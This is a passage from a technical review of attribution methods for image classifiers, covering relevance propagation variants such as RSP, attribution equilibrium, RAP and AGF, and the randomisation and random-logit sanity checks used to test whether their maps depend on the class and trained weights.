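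The method then scales the positive scores to sum to twice the size of the negative ones, which keeps the total from being zero. It passes positive and negative relevance down separately, using a formula that replaces the layer's weights with a gradient with respect to those weights. For a weighted sum, this gradient contains only activations and relevance, so the weights drop out. In a layer with a single position, such as the example layer, the formula divides relevance in proportion to squared activations. With activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, unit 4 would receive a twelfth of the relevance, as much as units 2 and 3, even though it feeds no unit in the next layer. At least as printed, RSP uses a layer's trained weights only indirectly, through the activations they produce.

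RSP uses a simpler form of RAP's uniform shift. It doubles every score and subtracts the layer's average score per active unit, so scores below half that average become negative. With four active units and a total of 4, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a score of 0.4 becomes −0.2. The threshold of half the average doesn't depend on how much cancellation a layer contains. As a result of the shift, blue in the finished map can mark either another class's object or unimportant background, because both can have negative scores.

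### Attribution equilibrium

In 2022, Nam and Lee changed the starting point again with a method they called gradient hedging, after the financial practice of offsetting a risk with an opposite position. It also starts from a Grad-CAM-like map in the last convolutional layer, but it does not subtract the maps of other classes. It keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM discards, since a unit with a negative gradient already lowers the target's logit. The journal version, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*, renames the method and defines the evidence for a decision as the gap between positive and negative influences.

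The method scales the positive and negative scores so that both groups have the same total absolute value, then multiplies the positive group by $\gamma$, a number between 1 and 2 that the user chooses. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the gamma rule of LRP. For example, the absolute values of the starting scores 3, 1 and −2 sum to 6. Scaling each group to that size gives 4.5, 1.5 and −6. With $\gamma = 1$ the total is 0, and with $\gamma = 2$ the scores become 9, 3 and −6, which sum to 6. A smaller $\gamma$ leaves less positive relevance to distribute and confines it to a smaller part of the image.

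In each layer below, the method combines four terms:

- It divides positive and negative relevance separately, in proportion to each unit's activation times the absolute size of its weight.
- It shares out the positive relevance a second time among all active units by weight alone, which reduces the advantage of very active units at edges and watermarks.
- It shares out the negative relevance a second time among inactive units.
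- It subtracts the same amount from every active unit, as in RAP.

Under RAP, inactive units stayed at zero and could rank above active units with little influence. Sharing negative relevance among the inactive units prevents this in many cases, but relevance is then not conserved in the original sense. The scores in a layer sum to zero when $\gamma = 2$ and to less than zero when $\gamma$ is smaller, so a pixel's score is no longer a share of the logit.

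Nam and Lee tested which terms matter with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside an object of the explained class. On VGG-16, dividing relevance by activation and weight gave a hit rate of 83.9% by itself. Adding the uniform shift raised this to 87.2%, and also adding the two extra divisions did not change it. On a subset of difficult images, the same three settings scored 69.6%, 73.2% and 74.8%. So most of the gain came from the shift that RAP had introduced.

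### Class sensitivity in the later methods

The pointing game is also a rough test of class sensitivity. If an image contains a dog and a cat that don't overlap, a map that is the same for both classes can hit only one of them. The table gives the percentage of hits on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, counting every class that people had labeled.

| Method | VGG-16, all images | VGG-16, difficult images | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, difficult images |
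|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 75.8 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 59.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| RSP, other predicted classes hostile | 84.9 | 71.2 | 85.9 | 74.9 |
| RSP, all other classes hostile | 78.5 | 62.7 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Attribution equilibrium (2022 version) | 87.8 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 79.7 |

Nam and Lee left RAP out of their comparison because its maps barely change with the class. Guided backpropagation, which has the same weakness, falls far behind Grad-CAM on the difficult images. Both later methods stay much closer to Grad-CAM, so they restored most of the class sensitivity that RAP lacked.

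The best choice of hostile classes for RSP depends on the network. On ResNet-50, treating all other classes as hostile worked better. In their discussion of RSP's failures, Nam and colleagues suggest this is because ResNet sometimes assigns one object to two classes based on different features. The starting maps of the two predicted classes then overlap and partly cancel.

Neither RSP nor attribution equilibrium clearly beats Grad-CAM at finding the right object, and on ResNet-50 both score lower. This is unsurprising, because both take their class information from the same gradients in the same layer as Grad-CAM. Below that layer, they divide relevance without regard to the sign of a weight, as RAP mostly does, so their rules cannot recover a distinction between classes that the starting map missed. They do add detail to Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's unclipped map was positive over 69.8%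 of the image on average, compared with 36.4% for RSP and 12.5% for attribution equilibrium.

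## Testing whether a map depends on the class and the trained weights

The pointing game uses a single pixel of each map and requires the locations of the objects. Two other checks compare whole maps and don't require those locations. The first changes only the class being explained, and the second changes only the network.

### The two procedures

The random-logit check compares the map for an image's correct class with a map computed from the logit of another class, picked at random. The usual measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. Some similarity is legitimate, since two breeds of dog, for example, share fur and legs. But a map that stays the same for almost any class can't explain why the network chose a particular class.

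Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test of whether a map depends on the network's trained weights. They replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The map should change, because debugging a network requires a map that depends on its weights.

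Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, its maps can't reflect how images relate to labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the failing maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

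With gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs, and stayed well above zero when they took absolute values.

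### Which propagation rules failed

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended both checks to relevance propagation. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images. They ran each test on 200 validation images.

For z-plus, alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, guided backpropagation and several related methods, the map for a random class was almost identical to the map for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, z-plus was used to produce maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the paper reports a difference of 0.000371, which is probably an average per pixel.

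Randomising the layers of VGG-16, starting from the last, divided the methods into the same groups. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the 2018 code for guided backpropagation that had kept the maps unchanged even when the lower layers were random. After the bug was fixed, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random, so guided backpropagation still fails the test.

Another experiment kept the trained weights and randomised the relevance. The researchers replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers and propagated these down. They repeated this with different random numbers and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two long random lists start with a similarity close to 0. At the lowest layers, the similarity was at least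 0.99 under every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which is described below. Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ produced weaker alignment on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Under z-plus, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

### Why the maps converge

Under z-plus, the relevance of a lower layer is a matrix times the relevance of the layer above:

$$R^{\text{lower}} = Z\,R^{\text{upper}}, \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}$$

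Column $j$ gives the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to each unit in the layer below. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.75, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.6). These are the shares that A and B used under z-plus in the example layer, except that here both units pass relevance to the same two units below. The table tracks a relevance of 1 through the layers, starting from each unit in turn.

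| Layers passed | Start at the first unit | Start at the second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.6625, 0.3375) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.1225 |
| 3 | (0.6319, 0.3681) | (0.589, 0.411) | 0.0429 |
| 10 | (0.61540, 0.38460) | (0.61537, 0.38463) | 0.00003 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.35, because both results are weighted averages of the same two columns, and such averages lie closer together than the columns do. If the two starting points are two classes, their maps are practically identical after ten layers.

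The product of the ten matrices therefore has two almost equal columns. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank 1, so it turns any starting relevance into a multiple of the same map. Scaling the map for display removes the size of that factor but keeps its sign. In the experiments, a randomised last layer sometimes gave a negative logit, and z-plus then made the whole map negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and reported the higher similarity.

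An infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix never widens this angle, and under these conditions the angle shrinks to zero.

The exclusions matter for convolutions. Two columns are perpendicular when their units share no inputs with a positive contribution. This happens with units at different positions in a layer with one-by-one filters. There, the channel scores converge separately at each position, and one position can still receive more relevance than another. Three-by-three filters overlap, so relevance also mixes across the image, though more slowly than in a dense layer.

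Networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence has to be measured. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of VGG-16's sizes, the columns became equal to within rounding error after seven layers. The simulation treated every convolution as covering a single position, so it shows the speed of convergence within a position, not across the image.

Negative entries can prevent convergence. With columns of (1.5, −0.5) and (−1, 2), which also sum to 1, the difference between the two starting points is multiplied by 2.5 at every layer instead of shrinking. LRP-0 has such entries, and its maps for different classes stay different. The same growth can magnify small disturbances, which is consistent with the noise in its maps. But a few negative entries aren't enough to prevent convergence, since alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ has them and still converged. In simulations,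 chains of random matrices converged as long as the weight on their negative entries stayed below about 4, so the researchers added $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ to their tests.

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, so no fixed matrix describes it. In earlier theoretical work, Nie and colleagues found that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

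Several users of LRP had already noticed the insensitivity and proposed fixes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that others could miss it because people easily blame the network for a strange map, and because most test images show only one object, on which a map for any class looks right. They also acknowledge that some applications don't need the upper layers. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, simple local features already predict the disease, and the image contains no evidence for another class.

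### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference input, such as an all-zero or blurred image. It replaces the gradient with the average slope between the two inputs. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient at $x = 3$ is zero, but relative to a reference of 0, the output has risen by 1 and the input by 3. The slope is therefore 1/3, and the input receives a score of $1/3 \times 3 = 1$.

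DeepLIFT keeps separate positive and negative scores, but each influences the other. When a unit's activation exceeds its reference value, its positive score combines positive weights times the positive scores from the layer above with negative weights times the negative scores from that layer. Sixt and colleagues tested their theory by removing this mixing, so that each kind of score passed through its own chain of matrices. The altered method converged, as they had predicted.

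Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that DeepLIFT's maps change when a network's weights are randomized. One reason to expect this is that, in a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero reference, the simpler version of DeepLIFT gives the same map as gradient times input, which also depends on the weights.

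### RAP

Sixt and colleagues left RAP out of their evaluation, and their theorem doesn't cover it. RAP subtracts the same amount from every active unit, so its matrix has negative entries. These entries may or may not keep the maps for different classes distinct. The table shows how A and B of the example layer would each divide a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Shares from A | Shares from B | Cosine similarity |
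|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 0.33, −0.33, 0) | (−1.5, 1, 1.5, 0) | −0.64 |
| Z-plus | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.18 |
| RAP | (0.70, 0.20, 0.15, −0.05) | (0.28, 0.31, 0.51, −0.09) | 0.69 |

A and B distribute relevance much more similarly under RAP than under z-plus. Under z-plus, unit 1 receives relevance only from A, which it raises. Under RAP, it also receives relevance from B, which it lowers, and the uniform subtraction is too small to undo this. One tiny layer can't show what happens in VGG-16, but a rule can evidently produce negative scores without being sensitive to the class. RAP also takes absolute values just below the logits, which removes much of the difference between two classes before any convergence can begin.

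Gur and colleagues measured RAP's class sensitivity indirectly. They removed pixels from the ImageNet validation images, lowest-scoring first, and summarized VGG-19's accuracy as the area under a curve, where higher is better. They did this with maps for the predicted class and again with maps for the true class.

| Method | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 |
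| Z-plus | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Contrastive LRP | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 |

RAP scored 38.7 for both the predicted class and the true class, as a class-insensitive method would. This is weaker evidence of class insensitivity than it seems, because the two maps are the same whenever the network is right, so only misclassified images can change the average. The score for integrated gradients also hardly changed, although that method averages gradients and doesn't converge, so maps can differ even when their average scores are similar.

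Images with two objects give more direct evidence. Gur and colleagues propagated each object's class separately and showed that RAP and z-plus produce similar maps for both classes. It is safe to call RAP class-insensitive, as three of its developers have acknowledged, but nobody has shown that convergence to rank 1 is the cause. Their figures also don't show how RAP's maps would change if the weights were randomized.

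### Contrastive maps and layered rules

Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, computes one map for the target class and one for all the other classes together, then subtracts. In the version that Gur and colleagues give, the map for the other classes starts from their logits, each divided by the number of those classes. It is then rescaled to the same total as the target's map:

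$$R^{\text{contrastive}} = R^{\text{target}} - R^{\text{rest}}\, \frac{\sum_p R^{\text{target}}_p}{\sum_p R^{\text{rest}}_p}$$

In the earlier example of fur, ears and muzzle, with both logits at 4, z-plus gives the three features relevances of (2.67, 0, 1.33) for "dog" and (2.67, 1.33, 0) for "cat". Subtracting the "cat" values from the "dog" values gives (0, −1.33, 1.33), so the shared fur cancels and the features that distinguish the animals remain.

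Softmax-gradient LRP (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) takes its starting values from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to the logits. This gradient is $p_t(1 - p_t)$ for the target $t$ and $-p_t p_c$ for every other class $c$. With probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "bus", the starting values for "dog" as the target are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The map for "dog" therefore mainly contrasts it with "cat", the next most probable class.

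Both methods change where the propagation starts but keep the lower layers' rules. If these rules shrink the difference between two classes to 0.00003, subtraction leaves that 0.00003, which rescaling makes visible. In the two-unit example, the difference after 15 layers would be about 0.00000014, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. Real convolutions mix more slowly across positions, so more of the difference remains. Gur and colleagues found that both methods separated two objects in an image but strongly emphasized edges. Sixt and colleagues concluded that contrastive LRP doesn't remove the convergence. They didn't test softmax-gradient LRP, but the same argument applies to it.

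In composites of layer-dependent rules, LRP-0 prevents convergence in the dense layers, so convergence begins only where the alpha-beta rule takes over. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, which has three dense layers, the maps did change, but mostly by making some regions stronger and others weaker. The detail within each region stayed the same. This agrees with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' maps of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, where the composites found the right animal. Such maps may be enough for a user who only wants to know which animal the network used, but not for someone who wants to know whether the stripes or the ears led the network to classify it as a tiger cat.

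ResNet-50 is harder for composites. It has one dense layer, and the average-pooling below it gives every position in a 7-by-7 grid the same relevance pattern. A few 3-by-3 convolutions cover most of that grid, so relevance mixes across the whole image, and the composite didn't prevent global convergence. These tests used alpha-beta with $\alpha$ of 1 and 2 in the convolutions, so they don't show whether the gamma recipes also converge. Those recipes stay close to LRP-0 in the upper convolutions and so keep more negative entries. AGF instead uses gradient information in every layer.

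### The case against randomisation tests

In 2022 Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, replied to Adebayo's and Sixt's papers. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly when the researchers randomised weights, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, which replaces the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Both tests are meant to measure the quality of an explanation, so at least one must be misleading in some way.

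One objection concerns noise. SSIM is a product, and one of its factors measures how far the scores in two patches $A$ and $B$ vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $c$ is a constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero on average and this factor is small. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

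The other objection is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If these don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five seeds. The LRP maps kept many of their structures, such as facial features and the outline of a fish, while lake and grass stayed irrelevant.

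Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the strong group adds a positive amount to a unit in the layer above. By a theorem in the paper, the probability that the weak group adds more is then about 3%. If there are a hundred weak units for every strong one, the probability rises to 25%, so the effect depends on how concentrated the activity is.

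Skip connections preserve even more of the original output. When the researchers randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with their old values, because the skip connection carried the signal past the random layer. The network had changed little, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on the weights, but they reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

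Their arguments rule out using SSIM scores to compare, say, the gradient with a gamma composite, and treating a map's partial survival under random upper layers as evidence of a fault. But they don't answer Sixt and colleagues' main argument. The random-logit check randomises no weights, so the survival of old activations can't explain its result. Noise might account for part of the low similarity among gradient methods, but it can't explain why z-plus maps for a cat and a spaniel have a similarity of nearly 1. Two classes may share irrelevant regions such as the lake, but a faithful method should still distinguish them somewhere. The alignment of random relevance also happened in trained networks and didn't involve SSIM.

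LRP's success in occlusion tests doesn't show that its maps depend on the class either. On an image with one object, a map of whatever is conspicuous will often mark the pixels that matter for the predicted class, even if the map would be the same for every other class. Guided backpropagation did well in these tests although its maps ignore the last layer. The alignment results, however, don't rule out maps that depend on the class. In convolutional layers, the 0.99 is a median of similarities measured separately at each position, so a method can reach it and still send more relevance to the dog for "dog" and to the cat for "cat".

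In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a different objection to the 2018 tests, arguing that the choice of task confounds the results. When the input is a digit on an empty background, for example, trained and untrained networks both have little else to respond to, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the weights.

### Revised tests since 2024

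Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomisation test. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from noise. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, which destroys the trained features at once instead of leaving them in place.

Averaging made the gradient methods score worse and hardly affected z-plus or guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain about a tenth of the gap. Some noise probably remains after averaging 50 copies, although averaging more copies changed the scores little.

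The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. A positive $q$ is good, since a random network should give a less orderly map. But a histogram ignores where the scores are. If the relevance moved from the dog to the sky and kept the same mix of values, $q$ would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map.

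Other researchers quickly adopted the efficient test. *REPEAT* (2024) applies it to estimates of uncertainty in explanations of networks that have no class outputs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies both it and the random-logit check to classifiers of satellite and aerial images. Using both makes sense because a test that randomises the whole network can't show whether a map depends on the class.

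The scores are easy to misread. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) treats lower values as better for the original, smooth and efficient tests, although higher is better in the efficient one. Its scores for Grad-CAM were all zero or very small, and the study concludes that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM. But at least in the efficient test, a score near zero means that the random network's map was about as complex as the original, not that the test is unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

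*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a complementary test by Kindermans and colleagues. The test alters a network without changing its behavior, so any change in the map counts against the method. Z-plus can also fail such a test, as the example of merging batch normalisation with a negative scale showed.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph-based weather models, adds the controls that the 2018 test lacked. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with one another, and both kinds with the input. For example, if the trained and random maps correlate at 0.5 and the random maps also correlate with one another at 0.5, the shared architecture and input may explain all of the similarity. If the random maps correlate with one another at only 0.1, the similarity between the trained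 and random maps still needs an explanation.

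## Attribution-guided factorisation

Most propagation rules use the chosen class only once, at the logit, and its influence fades as relevance moves back towards the input. Attribution-guided factorisation (AGF) reintroduces the class at every convolutional layer, using gradients for that class. Gur and colleagues wanted maps as detailed as those of relevance propagation and as class-specific as those of Grad-CAM.

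Running Grad-CAM on a lower, finer layer doesn't achieve this. When Gur and colleagues tried it on VGG-19, the score in their pixel-removal test fell from 37.8 to 29.9 at four layers down and to 16.0 at eight.

### Saliency bias

Saliency bias is the tendency of strong activations to dominate an attribution map whichever class is explained. It can arise because a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose a photo's dog features have an activation of 10 and its cat features an activation of 2. If the cat logit weights them by 0.3 and 1, they contribute 3 and 2. A map for "cat" then highlights the dog more than the cat, although the cat logit gives more weight to each unit of cat activation.

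The dog features did add more to the cat logit, so the map is biased only if the user wants it to show which pixels belong to the cat.

Gur and colleagues argue that saliency bias is why all earlier attempts failed to explain anything except a network's top prediction. Their evidence is mainly that the LRP and RAP maps are similar for photos with two objects. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for z-plus would also make the maps similar, whether or not one object has stronger activations than the other. Both explanations could be true, since convergence explains why the maps agree and strong activations may explain where the shared map is brightest, but the photos aren't enough to distinguish between them.

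### The starting score

AGF starts from a modified softmax. Write $y_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $y_t$ for the logit of the target:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(y_t \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{y - y_t}{\sigma}\Big)^2\right)\right), \qquad \sigma = \max_c |y_c - y_t|$$

The exponential is 1 for the target and falls to 0.61 for the class whose logit is farthest from the target's. Each class therefore gets a score for how close its logit is to the target's, and the target gets the highest score if its logit is positive. The table shows three classes, with the second as the target, before and after subtracting 9 from every logit.

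| | First class | Target | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| AGF's softmax | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Logits minus 9 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Plain softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| AGF's softmax | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

In the upper half, AGF raises the target from 0.12 to 0.59, so the network's most probable class no longer dominates the explanation. In the lower half, the probabilities are the same, but the target logit is negative. Multiplying by it reverses the order, so the class farthest from the target comes first. If the target logit is zero, all classes tie.

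The experiments largely avoided this case. On PASCAL VOC, Gur and colleagues explained only classes with a probability above 0.5, which means a positive logit if the classifier used the usual sigmoid. The case could easily arise when someone asks why a network did *not* detect a cat.

The units just below the logits then receive their activation times the gradient of the target's new probability:

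$$R_i = m_i\, \frac{\partial \hat{y}_t}{\partial m_i}$$

This gradient can have the wrong sign when there are few classes. With logits of 10, 8 and 2, raising the target's logit from 8 to 9 brings it closer to the leading class, which then takes a larger share of the softmax. The target's new probability drops from 0.59 to 0.52. Features that support the target would then start with negative relevance, at least if the software differentiates the whole formula.

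ImageNet's thousand classes mostly prevent this, because the low-scoring classes together receive nearly all of the softmax probability. Suppose the top class has a logit of 12, the target 10, one class −5 and the other 997 classes 0. Raising the target's logit to 11 then increases its new probability from 0.7% to 1.0%.

### Two ways of passing relevance down

In each layer, AGF computes two maps from the relevance $R_j$ of the layer above. The first uses the absolute sizes of the contributions:

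$$C_i = \sum_j \frac{|m_i w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |m_{i'} w_{i'j}|}\, R_j$$

The second leaves out the activations and divides relevance by the sizes of the weights alone:

$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'j}|}\, R_j$$

On the example layer, where units A and B have relevances of 3 and 2, the first formula gives (2.55, 1.1, 1.35, 0) and the second gives (1.33, 1.67, 2, 0). Unit 1, which has an activation of 3 while the other units have 1, ranks first in map $C$. It ranks last among the connected units in map $A$ because its weights are the smallest overall. Gur and colleagues added $A$ to make the method less sensitive to texture. In their pictures of the separate components, $A$ is blurrier than $C$ and less concentrated on edges.

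The formulas above divide by each upper unit's own total, but the general rule printed in the AGF paper divides by the total over all upper units, which breaks conservation. On the example layer, it would turn a relevance of 5 into 2.38. The group's transformer paper uses the denominator that conserves relevance, so the AGF version is probably a misprint.

Map $C$ is the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues once used as a counterexample. It can rank inputs wrongly, as a small network from *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two inputs contribute 2 and −1 to one hidden unit and −5 and 6 to another, so both hidden units output 1. Vukadin and colleagues use the network to criticise z-plus, which credits the two inputs equally, because they argue that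 the second deserves three times as much. If each hidden unit has a relevance of 1, AGF's formula gives 1.12 to the first input and 0.88 to the second. This ranking is wrong if the output is the sum of the hidden units, since removing the first input would then raise the output from 2 to 6.

Under both formulas, a unit gets negative relevance only if it feeds units that already have negative relevance. Both formulas also multiply relevance by matrices without negative entries. Such matrices make the maps for different classes converge, so the rest of the method has to keep the maps distinct.

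### Factorising a layer

The factorisation splits the positions in a layer into foreground and background. It treats each position as a list of channel values. Using map $C$ as a guide requires one guide value per position.

1. Divide all the channel values by the largest one and apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. Average the lists at the positions where the guide is positive to get a typical foreground list $f$. Average the lists at the remaining positions to get a typical background list $b$.
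3. At each position, find the two weights for which $w_f f + w_b b$ comes closest to that position's own list, measured by the sum of squared errors.
4. Set negative weights to zero and subtract: $F = w_f - w_b$.

A layer with two channels and four positions is enough to see the effect.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
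| Guide | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Foreground weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Result $F$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The scaled activations are 1 and 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 and 0.50. The foreground list is (0.73, 0.50), the average of the first two positions. The background list is (0.62, 0.62), the average of the last two. Position 4 has the list (0.50, 0.73), which equals twice the background minus the foreground, so its weights are 2 for the background and −1 for the foreground. The method replaces the −1 with zero.

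The guide put position 3 in the background, but the factorisation moves it to the foreground because its channel values match the foreground exactly. This is useful if position 3 is a part of the cat that the guide missed, but it adds part of the wrong animal if position 3 is a patch of similar fur on the dog.

Gur and colleagues call this step non-negative matrix factorisation, which means splitting a table of numbers into two smaller tables without negative entries. Most versions adjust both tables repeatedly until their product approximates the original. AGF fixes one table from the guide and solves for the other once, which is fast because each position has only two unknowns. However, this makes AGF dependent on the guide. If all the guide's values have the same sign, one of the groups is empty and its average is undefined.

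AGF factorises the activations and their gradients separately and keeps only the positive part of each result, giving the maps $F_x$ and $F_\nabla$. The gradients are those of the target's probability under the modified softmax, so they carry information about the chosen class into the layer.

### The residual

A fourth map, $M$, is computed by multiplying each activation by its gradient, averaging over the channels, setting negative results to zero and dividing by the maximum. Unlike Grad-CAM, it uses each position's own gradient, so it keeps differences between positions within a channel.

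AGF adds everything except $C$ into a residual:

$$r = A + F_\nabla + \frac{F_x + M}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

The fraction weights $F_x$ and $M$ by the sigmoid of the guide $C$, which is close to 1 where $C$ is strongly positive, 0.5 where it is zero and close to 0 where it is strongly negative. It weights only these two maps because both depend directly on the activations, which lets saliency bias back in. Gur and colleagues show this with a photo that the network classified as "dog". When the method explained "cat", $F_x$ also highlighted the dog in several layers.

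In the example, suppose the gradients at the four positions are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 in channel 1 and 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.2 in channel 2. Then $F_\nabla$ and $M$ both equal (1, 1, 0, 0), so neither supports position 3. For simplicity, every map in the table has one value per position, and the values of $A$ are invented to have the same total as $C$.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
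|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| $A$ | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| $F_\nabla$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $F_x + M$, weighted | 1.91 | 1.76 | 0.27 | 0 | 3.94 |
| $C$ plus residual | 7.91 | 6.76 | −1.73 | −3 | 9.94 |
| After the shift | 5.92 | 4.78 | −3.71 | −4.98 | 2 |

The weighting cuts the mistaken 1 at position 3 to 0.27, and the position stays in the background.

Dense layers have no grid of positions, so AGF uses a simpler procedure for them. It passes down only $C$ until it reaches the dense layer next to the convolutions. At that layer, it reshapes the activations and gradients back into a grid and adds $M$ as the whole residual.

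### Restoring the total

The residual brings in relevance that the upper layer never had. In the example, the total rises from 2 to 9.94. AGF removes the surplus as RAP does, by subtracting the same amount from the units of the layer:

$$R_i = C_i + r_i - \frac{\sum_{i'} r_{i'}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units where $C$ is not zero. Each position in the example loses 7.94/4, or 1.98. As printed, the formula subtracts this amount from every unit, which restores the total only if no unit has $C = 0$. If a layer has four units, one of them with $C = 0$, and the residual sums to 3, each unit loses 1 and the layer loses 4 instead of 3. Subtracting only from the units counted in $N$ fixes the total, but the units with $C = 0$ then keep their full residual, and the other units are reduced to offset it.

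Vukadin and colleagues call RAP's uniform subtraction "arbitrary" and say its developers never justified it. The objection applies at least as much to AGF, because AGF subtracts a residual that its designers chose to add, whereas the surplus RAP subtracts comes from its own division of relevance. AGF's subtraction would restore the total even if the residual were random numbers, so conservation is no evidence that an AGF map is right.

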